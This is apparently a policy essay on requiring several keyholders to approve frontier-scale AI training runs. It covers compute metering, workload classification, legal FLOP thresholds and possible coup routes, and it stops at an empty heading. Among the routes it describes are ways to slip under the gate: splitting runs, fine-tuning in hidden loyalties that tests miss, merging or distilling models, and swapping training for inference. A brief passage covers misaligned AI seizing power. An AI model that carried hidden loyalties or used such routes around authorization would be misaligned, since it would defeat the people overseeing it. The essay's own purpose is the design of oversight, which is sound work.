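# Metering and classifying AI workloads so that only frontier-scale runs need multi-party authorization

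## What the gate does and what it has to measure

Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of tens of thousands of specialised chips, which work on a single job for weeks or months. Whoever controls such a cluster largely decides alone what runs on it. Under multi-party authorization, the hardware would block any run above a certain size (the threshold) until several independent parties (the keyholders) had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The mechanism that blocks the run is called the authorization gate.

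Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described the idea as shared control over a "start switch", with digital votes and vetoes. Chips would start only jobs that every party had signed. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorised person acts. They called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything entering or leaving. It could, for example, enforce a rule that large new training runs need the approval of several states.

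### Why several parties, and why only for large runs

One reason to require multi-party authorization for the largest runs is the fear that a few people could use advanced AI to take power. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It lists a small group gaining exclusive access to the most capable systems as one of three risk factors. That access is harder to get in secret if no company head, official or faction can start the largest runs alone. Another reason, given by Petrie and colleagues, is that states hesitate to restrain their own developers without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same.

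Sastry and colleagues warn that multi-party authorization could diffuse control or give enormous power to every party able to block a run. Much depends on how many signatures the gate needs. If it needs k out of n, then k keyholders must collude to approve a run they should not, and n − k + 1 must refuse to block one. If all five of five keyholders must sign, it takes five to approve a run improperly, but any one of them can block it. If only three of the five must sign, it takes three to do either.

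Nobody could apply an authorization rule to every job. People constantly start work on large clusters, including short experiments, weather models and answers to customers' questions. Ordinary computing would stall while keyholders read the requests, and keyholders with hundreds of requests a day would soon stop reading them. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend, as the first safeguard for any control on computing power, excluding small-scale AI work and everything that is not AI.

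This looks easy at the top of the range. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough cloud capacity for 10²⁶ operations costs at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory or a start-up could afford. (Their footnote prices a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The same inputs give about $520 million for 10²⁶.) It gets harder lower down, because enough chips sold for other purposes can together match a cluster of AI chips. A hundred high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so a low threshold would soon reach consumer hardware.

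Another worry is that a selective gate will not stay selective. In *Interim Report*, an earlier account of flexHEG, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggested guaranteeing chip owners that every chip could always return to a permanently approved baseline that limits only the size of the cluster. In that version, a quorum of k out of n keyholders signs updates to the chip's rules, which is only occasionally necessary. Sastry and colleagues instead envisage keyholders signing individual runs, which would recur with every large project and require a way to recognise a large project when it begins.

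### Operations, and the kinds of work that use them

Work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP per second is a speed. A limit on speed restricts how big a cluster may be, while a limit on FLOP restricts how much computation one run may use, however slowly it runs. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. The links that carry data between a cluster's chips are called the interconnect.

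A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. It handles text in tokens, fragments roughly the length of a short word. For a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, a standard approximation puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Passing a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. A model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) trained on 16.7 trillion tokens thus needs

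6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training takes several forms. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically using less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) takes this figure from earlier work on loopholes in compute thresholds. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the weights are adjusted to favour answers that scored well. Inference is the use of a model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot replies to a customer. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Because reinforcement learning involves generating many answers, part of the run is the same computation as inference, although the run as a whole is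 training.

### The example cluster

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips wait for data and for one another, so assume they average 40% of that peak. The cluster then delivers

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Multiplied by 100,000 chips, that is about 69 million chip-hours.

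The chip is close to an H100, for which Sastry and colleagues give a peak of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the 30% utilisation they assumed, the run would last nearly 39 days. The cluster is large but not extraordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the cluster's 100,000 chips would be about 0.5% of the total. It also gives a rule of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, which means the cluster would draw roughly 100 megawatts.

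Each chip's share of the 29-day training run is 10²¹ FLOP. A chip running a physics simulation on its own for 29 days at the same rate would also do 10²¹ FLOP, so no limit on FLOP per chip can distinguish the two. The cluster's total is not enough either. If the same 100,000 chips spent 29 days serving the trillion-parameter model to customers, again at 40% utilisation, they would process about 20 million tokens per second and also reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A gate based on the total would classify that month of inference as a frontier training run.

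### From the start of a job to its release

A gate that avoids both mistakes has to work through six steps:

1. A meter records how much work each chip does.
2. A classifier, or some other check, establishes what kind of work it is.
3. The counts from all chips that belong to the same run go into one total.
4. The gate compares that total with the threshold.
5. If the run will exceed the threshold, a request goes to the keyholders.
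6. With enough signatures the run continues, and without them it stops.

Keyholders can grant only what the meter can record. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents after their release, turns an approval into a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date. The chip halts when the budget is used up or the licence expires. The budget has to be in a unit that hardware can meter, such as FLOP, tokens or running time. Approval is slow and happens away from the chip, but the chip enforces the licence itself, without a network connection.

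Classification and adding up can also be used to rule out large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show that some computing power is not serving such a run. Either the hardware is incapable of it, for instance because its links to other chips are too slow, or the operator can show that a large enough share of the chip-hours went to other work. On the example cluster, an operator who accounted for all but 5 million of the month's chip-hours in this way would have shown that no run came near 69 million. In the flexHEG design, processors beside the chips would do the adding by exchanging authenticated records. They would certify that a model took less than a stated total without publishing the exact figure.

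If a run reached the threshold unannounced and had to wait for signatures, the example cluster would lose 2.4 million chip-hours a day, worth over $13 million at the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100. So a developer with nothing to hide would ask for authorization beforehand, and the count during the run would be there to catch undeclared runs and runs that outgrew their declaration. Ansari lists questions that are still unanswered: how to manage the keys, what happens when a keyholder fails to respond, who chooses the keyholders, and how much the procedure delays the start of a run.

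### The customer and the operator

How reliable these steps are depends on who is trying to evade them. A cloud customer rents chips in the provider's building and controls only its own software, so it can disguise a job or split it across several accounts, but it cannot tamper with the meter. The provider already records chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and it can suspend an account.

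An operator owns the hardware and the building, so it can alter firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), falsify logs, interfere with sensors or open the chips. The provider's records don't protect against this, because the operator either writes them or never deals with a provider. Ansari notes that both cloud records and cloud access controls miss hardware on a company's own premises. This is a problem for the argument that the gate would help prevent coups, because the people Forethought worries about most, heads of AI projects and of governments, are much more likely to control a data centre than to rent space in one.

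Operators also differ in the attacks they can mount. Ansari expects commercial firms to look mostly for logical weaknesses, such as poorly protected firmware or a flaw in the licence check. Well-funded groups outside government could add selective physical attacks, such as a voltage disturbance timed to corrupt the check. A state could edit a chip's circuits with laboratory equipment, but it would have to do so one chip at a time, which is implausible for 100,000 chips. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run, and Ansari considers it the more serious threat from states. He wants tampering to leave evidence for inspectors to find, much as in nuclear safeguards, and does not ask for hardware that no state can defeat.

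Another answer is to take the building out of the operator's sole control. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic taken outside the chips. If doubt remains, the inspectors can have the power cut. Cutting the power would work as a last resort even with an imperfect meter, but it would also stop the permitted jobs.

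### How ready the parts are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" means that engineering remains but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible designs without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts without a clear path to implementation. The ratings that bear on the gate are these:

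| Step | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cloud providers' records | Currently deployable |
| Measure | FLOP meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Classify | Workload classifier | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Add up | Certified totals from flexHEG processors | Requires R&D |
| Request approval | Multi-party cryptographic control | Speculative |
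| Stop | Suspension by the cloud provider | Currently deployable |
| Stop | Licence enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |

A provider could use existing parts to build most of a gate that constrains customers, and could collect the keyholders' approvals on paper. A gate that constrains the operator still needs research on the meter, the certified total and the stop, and the shared signature has no prototype.

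The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and secret or proprietary work may be further along. The designers of flexHEG were more hopeful. Their *Memo* (2024) placed the components at various points between early concept and advanced prototype and expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In August 2024 they reported work on a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, though they did not intend it to meet their full security requirements. Twenty months later, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. He said the same of the main alternative, a chip with thousands of small built-in switches that each need a valid licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes that alternative, also mentions that hardware controls could make it possible to require consent from several parties.

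Later work has not contradicted this. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four include approval before training, and three include licences checked by a chip's firmware. The comparison uses no readiness scale, but it describes the solutions for controlling known chips as proposed and not yet finalised.

Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that the parts that belong on the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. If work began in April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can require such features only while a handful of firms make nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's pessimistic scenario that leverage is eroding by about 2032.

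## Deciding which uses of compute need several parties' consent

A gate on large training runs helps prevent a seizure of power only if the plotters need one. Forethought's essay on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives reasons to doubt that they always would. Its three risk factors are exclusive access to the most capable systems, AI workforces that obey a single leader, and secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A leader could exploit any of these with a model that already exists. Plotters could run at least five kinds of workload, and a gate set at 10²⁶ FLOP of training would stop very few of them.

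### What each route to power would run

The clearest case is a company or government that secretly trains a model stronger than anyone else's. It would pre-train the model and then apply reinforcement learning, and a run large enough to overtake the frontier would presumably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. That would trigger the requirement for multi-party authorization, provided that the meter is accurate and nobody has split the run into smaller ones.

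To give a model a hidden loyalty, an insider could fine-tune it on examples in which it favours one person, under conditions that ordinary tests don't reproduce. Suppose the examples come to a billion tokens. For the trillion-parameter model, that takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The whole example cluster would finish this training in two and a half minutes, and 1,000 of its chips would take about four hours. The training would use 0.006% of the threshold compute, so it would not need multi-party authorization. The insider could also slip the examples into a large run that the keyholders have approved. They would then have unknowingly authorized the run that created the loyalty, because a request that states a run's size needn't reveal what is in a small part of its training data.

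Exclusive use of an existing model is inference. At 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter (one that the model uses on that token), the cluster's ceiling for a model with 10¹² of them is

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10⁷ tokens per second.

Real serving would rarely reach those 20 million tokens. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read all the active weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. At two bytes per weight, a single conversation needs about one operation for each byte read, while the chip could do almost 300 in that time, so it runs at about 0.3% of its peak. Conversations served in the same step share each read of the weights, and it takes about 120 conversations to reach the 40% assumed for the cluster. Output also falls because each conversation takes up memory for its own text so far, long texts need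 extra operations, and demand drops at night.

If one copy of the model generates 50 tokens per second, the ceiling corresponds to 400,000 copies running at once, and a tenth of the ceiling corresponds to 40,000. Running day and night, those 40,000 copies would match the hours of 168,000 people on a 40-hour week, though how much they got done would depend on how good the model was.

A plot may need far fewer copies. If 1,000 copies did the planning, each writing 50 tokens per second, they would need 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is 250 of the cluster's chips at 40% utilisation, or 2,500 at 4%. Running 1,000 copies, or even 400,000, would not trigger the training gate, because no weights change.

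Mass surveillance also relies on inference, and the compute it needs depends on how thoroughly the state wants to read what people write and say. If 100 million people each produce 5,000 tokens a day, the trillion-parameter model needs 10²⁴ FLOP a day to read everything, or about 29% of the cluster. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days without any training. A police force short of chips could have a model with 10 billion parameters read all the messages and forward 1 in 100 to the large one. Both models together would then need about 580 chips. A cyber campaign, like the planning staff, would run hundreds or thousands of copies of a model, in this case to look for weaknesses in other people's systems. Its compute use would resemble a software company's.

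Replacing officials takes more compute. If copies of the model replaced 100,000 officials and each wrote 50 tokens per second without pause, they would produce 5 million tokens per second, a quarter of the cluster's ceiling. Replacing soldiers is different because a drone or robot has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. It would run a smaller model on its own processor instead of in a data centre. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that no provider can monitor a model running on its owner's machine.

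Replacing officials and soldiers with AI also removes the people who might refuse an order. A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that a person who attempts an AI-enabled coup would probably also make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those of the people in charge, to take power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to control it. If the commenter is right, keyholders have a reason to worry about replacing people with AI even when they trust the leader who proposes it.

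### The case for gating training

So only one of the five routes reliably triggers the training gate. The gate still matters for the other four, because they all start from a trained model and what they can achieve depends on how capable it is. A plotter with the same model as everyone else faces opponents with equally good planning and cyber defences. To gain a decisive lead, the plotter needs a model that the others lack, and the direct way to get one is to train it in secret. A training gate therefore limits the strongest capability that any faction can acquire alone.

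Runs of this size are also rare enough for people to consider each one. The example cluster could complete at most 12 a year. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide would make about 200 such clusters, which could complete around 2,500 runs a year if they did nothing else. If a tenth of their time went to such runs, the keyholders would receive about five requests a week.

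Requiring consent before training also gives keyholders time to respond. If a run takes 29 days, they have at least that long before anyone can use the finished model. They can prepare defences, or make their consent depend on outside tests for hidden loyalties or on wider access to the model. Refusing a training run doesn't take away a service that anyone already relies on, whereas refusing to let an existing model run could cut off hospitals and businesses the same day.

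Training is also easier to find and count. Ansari's hardware taxonomy gives the usual grounds for governing AI through compute: training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations are measurable. The planning staff's 250 chips would draw about a quarter of a megawatt, compared with roughly 100 megawatts for the example cluster, and would be much easier to hide. And a request to train a model needn't contain anything a customer has typed.

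### The case against

A training gate does nothing about models that already exist when it comes into force, and it does little about a new model once the keyholders have approved the run. The developer then holds the weights and decides alone who may use them. Between the end of training and the public release, a few people inside the company could have sole use of the strongest system in the world. The law offers little help. According to Ansari, the EU AI Act covers systems that a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties apply to inference.

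Compute used after training can also replace some training compute. Ansari lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from a run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model already trained, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. He takes the list from Pistillo and Villalobos, two researchers on compute thresholds. In his illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at greater length or tries each problem many times.

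The example cluster completes 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A plotter could train the smaller model in that time and spend the rest of the month on inference without ever triggering the authorization requirement. But the factor of 100 is illustrative, not measured, and trading training for inference can't work equally well for every task. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check which of them worked, as with an attack on a computer system, and less with judging whether a general will stay loyal. The objection is therefore strongest for cyber operations and weaker for political planning.

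According to Ansari, for measures that can apply to either training or inference, such as metering and licensing, controlling training gives about as much coverage as controlling inference if the activity of concern happens mainly in training and developers can't shift much compute from training to inference. A secret frontier run meets the first condition, but surveillance, planning and automated administration don't, because almost all their compute is inference. Fine-tuning a model to have a hidden loyalty is training, but it uses far too little compute to reach the threshold.

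Critics of compute thresholds draw different conclusions from this. Hooker, whose work Ansari summarises, thinks that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds as a practical device if regulators also test models and monitor them after release. Ansari would keep the threshold to identify models that may be dangerous, then use other controls. His position fits the evidence on coups best, because requiring several parties to approve large training runs makes a secret lead harder to build, but somebody still has to control what happens to the model after training.

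### Three ways to gate use

Providers already have many of the tools needed to control inference, because they use them for billing and to prevent abuse. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and rated 20 mechanisms on the same four-point scale as in his hardware study. He gave the top rating, "currently deployable", to 15 of them, including token counts for each request, account identification, rate limits and suspension of access. That rating means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology in production, not that a regulator could rely on it. A second rater repeated seven of the ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

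A provider could use these tools to restrict large-scale inference. For example, it could require any customer or internal project to get the keyholders' consent before using more than a tenth of the example cluster. This rule would cover the automated civil service and the surveillance programme that uses the large model to read everything. It would not cover the planning staff, the cyber campaign or the form of surveillance that uses less compute.

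Ordinary customers already face stricter limits than that. Anthropic's Tier 4 allows up to 10 million input tokens per minute, which would be 0.8% of the cluster's ceiling for a model with 10¹² active parameters. The full surveillance programme would need about 35 times as much. But Anthropic sets that limit for its customers, and no outside party limits how much Anthropic's own staff can use.

The public is the heaviest legitimate user of inference. A chatbot with 100 million daily users who each account for 10,000 tokens needs 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, twice as much as the surveillance programme. Both would need multi-party consent, and any keyholders able to block it could take a popular service away from its users. One standing approval for the whole service would avoid delays, but the keyholders would still know little about who was using it and why. They might have to look at the queries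 to tell a chatbot from a surveillance system.

For users, this loss of privacy may be the biggest drawback. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and he says it is unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow enough of it. Google's platform already keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including some of Anthropic's. A gate that gave outside keyholders access to such records would intrude on the privacy of people who had no part in any plot.

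If every use of a large cluster needed several parties' consent, there would be no need to classify the work. The United States briefly had a reporting rule that was also based on cluster size. As Ansari recounts in the hardware taxonomy, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, until another order revoked it in January 2025. The example cluster has a peak of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, which equals the rule's compute threshold.

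The world has at most about 200 clusters of this size, so keyholders could license each one annually by deciding about four cases a week. But the same licence would cover a weather model, a chatbot and a surveillance programme. Keyholders would learn more if every job needed separate consent, but this would bring back the delays that make a universal gate unworkable. An idle day on the example cluster costs over $13 million by the earlier estimate, and customers would probably pay for some of the waiting through higher prices. Scientists would also lose their exemption for non-AI work.

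The remaining option is to require consent for changes to deployed models. Keyholders would approve a particular set of weights after testing, and the chips serving that model would run only weights with the same digital fingerprint. Fine-tuning would change the fingerprint however little compute it used, so the new weights would need their own approval. This option requires a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running.

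Nvidia documents such a feature for its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four providers offers it through its inference service. Ansari therefore rates attested inference as near-term, roughly two to three years away. Two stronger methods still need research. One would attach a certificate to every answer, identifying the input and the model that produced it. The other, a zero-knowledge proof, would show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Generating such proofs for frontier models takes far too much compute for commercial use.

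The case for checking weights is that one person may be able to remove the other safeguards. Qi and colleagues, whose experiments Ansari cites, showed that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training. Separate filters, account limits and suspension can still work after that, but only if the person who changes the weights doesn't also control the platform. The head of an AI company may control both. Attestation at least shows which model is running, but it doesn't show that the model is honest. If the keyholders tested weights that already contained a loyalty and missed it, they would approve it along with everything else.

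If every model needed several parties' consent, developers would have to wait for signatures before fixing a fault, and customers who fine-tune their own versions would generate more requests than any panel could read. The keyholders could spare most customers this by requiring consent only for models that serve armed forces, government departments and the developers' own staff, where a hidden loyalty could do the most harm.

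The table shows which gate would fire on each route, assuming the workloads described above and an accurate meter.

| Route | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | More than a tenth of the cluster for inference | Any use of a large cluster | Changes to deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly training a stronger model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning in a hidden loyalty | No | No | Not on 1,000 separate chips | Yes, if the keyholders have already approved the model |
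| Planning staff of 1,000 copies | No | No | Not on 250 separate chips | No |
| Surveillance with the large model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surveillance with a small model first | No | No | Not on 580 separate chips | No |
| Cyber campaign of 1,000 copies | No | No | Not on 250 separate chips | No |
| Replacing 100,000 officials | No | Yes | Yes | Only if someone alters the weights |
| Robot soldiers with their own processors | No | No | No | Only if those processors check the weights |

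Requiring several parties' consent for frontier-scale training, combined with a narrow check on weights, seems the best compromise. It covers secret training and later tampering, and places almost no burden on ordinary users. Extending the requirement to large-scale inference or whole clusters would also cover the biggest surveillance and administration systems, but it would give keyholders control over services the public uses every day. A careful plotter could also stay below the limit by using a smaller model.

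### When the plotter runs the platform

Ansari also rated each of his 20 mechanisms against adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner) at three levels of capability. Thirteen were adequate against the least capable users, but none was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and 17 were inadequate. Nobody checked these ratings independently, but the pattern makes sense because most of the mechanisms depend on an honest platform, and a state can run the model on a platform of its own.

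The three mechanisms that kept a partial rating were attested inference, signed records of the actions a model takes, and rate limits. Rate limits are doubtful in this context. Ansari reasons that even a state with its own hardware must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government with 100,000 chips does not have to. The leaders of an AI company are in an even stronger position because they are both developer and deployer. Three-quarters of the ratings for developers are "not applicable" because the mechanisms act only after training.

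Independent keyholders could provide the independent authority that the platforms lack. In Ansari's comparison of political settings, attested inference can't work if the industry only regulates itself, because no independent party backs the signature. It becomes one of the main tools under an agreement between states, which can set up a shared body to check it. Keyholders from several governments or institutions could be that body, provided the operator can't forge the hardware's reports to them.

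None of the four gates would catch the planning staff of 1,000 copies, and a limit low enough to stop its 250 chips would also stop many universities and start-ups. The consent requirement would have to apply to the model itself. For example, the weights of the strongest models could be encrypted and the key divided among several parties, so that no one could load a private copy alone. Public services could run under a standing approval. An executive could still plan a coup with the company's approved internal copy, unless outsiders could inspect the logs of what the company's staff asked it. Such inspection would also be an intrusion, but it would affect the employees of a few companies rather than 100 million customers.

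## Setting the threshold and choosing what it counts

Several laws already single out AI models by training compute, with thresholds at 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds determine who must write documentation, run tests or report accidents, but none of the laws requires a developer to get permission before training. A multi-party authorization system can reuse their numbers and counting rules, though some of these work badly when crossing the threshold stops the chips.

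### The lines in current and past law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only predicts the weather falls outside this definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a meter that only counts operations isn't enough to apply it.

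These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably an error and not a sign of a revision.

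California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The act originally covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

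Dropping the cost condition makes the threshold more stable. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the 29-day run on the example cluster costs about $390 million. If the price fell below $1.44 per chip-hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and no longer be covered by the law.

Executive Order 14110, the revoked US order, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training runs, separate from its criterion for clusters. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the order's duty to report plans for training runs, but mistakenly gives the threshold as a speed of 10²⁶ FLOP per second. Reaching that speed would take a million example clusters running at their peak.

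| Rule | Line in FLOP | Status in October 2026 | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ | Non-binding interpretation of the AI Act | 42 minutes |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines since August 2026 | 2.9 days |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed in September 2025 | 29 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | 29 days |
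| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | 29 days |

### How many runs each line would stop

In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might have been. It is uncertain how many models a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered by now, because there are no public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026.

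The supply of chips at least limits the number of requests. Assuming the same share of chip time, the earlier estimate of about five requests a week at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP rises to about 50 at 10²⁵ and nearly 5,000 at 10²³.

A lower threshold also brings smaller sites into scope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors may have to monitor groups of around 5,000 chips, because several such groups could train one model together. With the example cluster's chips, a single group of that size would take 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 58 days to reach 10²⁵, and 14 hours to reach 10²³.

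The threshold should be low enough that nobody can train a dangerous model alone. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, someone plotting to seize power could use 9.9 × 10²⁵ without authorization. If a model of that size is enough to succeed, the threshold is too high, however accurate the meter. Nobody has shown how much compute that would take, and the amount changes as training methods improve. For reporting, a regulator can set a low threshold and excuse harmless models afterwards, as the AI Act does by letting a provider argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Requiring authorization at the same low threshold would leave chips idle each time a harmless run was stopped, which favours 10²⁶ as a starting point.

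### Whose total it is

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ compute threshold and a large frontier developer by gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that most of the law's requirements apply only if both thresholds are met. New York first defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state then adopted the same revenue test.

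A revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but it would defeat an authorization requirement meant to prevent coups. A military laboratory has no revenue, a start-up can pay for training with its investors' money, and a chip can't check either one's accounts.

The AI Act's duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they also apply to some internal uses, such as those that affect people's rights. Authorization can't depend on either event, because a plotter may never sell the model and would use it only after training. California's definition fits better, since the National Law Review describes it as covering anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model.

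The gate also has to count related operations together. Suppose a developer trains two models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which takes the example cluster 17 days per model. If the developer then merges them by averaging their weights, the European Commission counts the merged model at the sum, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Merging takes hardly any compute, so the meter would show nothing unusual. To catch the merge, the gate would need a record attached to each set of weights showing how much compute went into it.

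A single total per developer would make that record unnecessary, because both runs would count towards it. But ten unrelated models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would together reach 10²⁶, and two colluding companies would have separate totals. A total per cluster is the easiest to measure, but it includes every customer's work and misses a run that moves to another building. The total per model is the one that matters for capability, so the gate should use it where the weights have a reliable record and the developer's total where they don't.

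### What enters the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. California's threshold also counts compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under the Commission's general rule, which is broader still, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

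The Commission's count includes the compute used to make synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. Suppose a trillion-parameter model generates 10¹³ tokens, using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer trains on the best tenth. The Commission also counts the compute for the discarded nine-tenths, because the developer had to generate all the tokens to select the best ones. If the rest of the training took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Counting only the kept tokens would give 9.2 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the data.

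The Commission doesn't count compute that researchers use only to learn something, such as exploratory experiments and failed attempts to generate synthetic data that they then discard. It also excludes tests of the model and the training of reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. These exclusions make sense when applied afterwards, but a gate has to count compute while the run is under way, before anyone knows whether the run will fail.

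Suppose a run fails after 20 days, at 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If failure reset the count to zero, an operator could report a failure, keep the weights and continue training from them. It would be safer to count every run and subtract its compute only if the developer proves that it has deleted the weights. Deletion is hard to prove because a copy is easy to hide.

The meter and the guidelines can also give different counts for an ordinary run. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The Commission excludes this repeated work from its count, but the chip still performs it. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, it adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. A run that counts as 10²⁶ FLOP under the guidelines could then show 1.33 × 10²⁶ on the meter.

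The most troublesome exclusion for a gate concerns distillation, in which a smaller or newer model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model. Providers must count the compute that generates those outputs, unless the data is public, but not the compute that trained the parent. A developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent and another 9 × 10²⁵ on its successor, including the outputs, and both models would stay below 10²⁶. Counting the parent's training compute in every case would be too strict, because a start-up that trained a model on the outputs of a frontier company's model would have to count all the compute used to train the frontier model. A gate could instead count the parent's training compute only when the same developer trained both models.

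### Changing someone else's model

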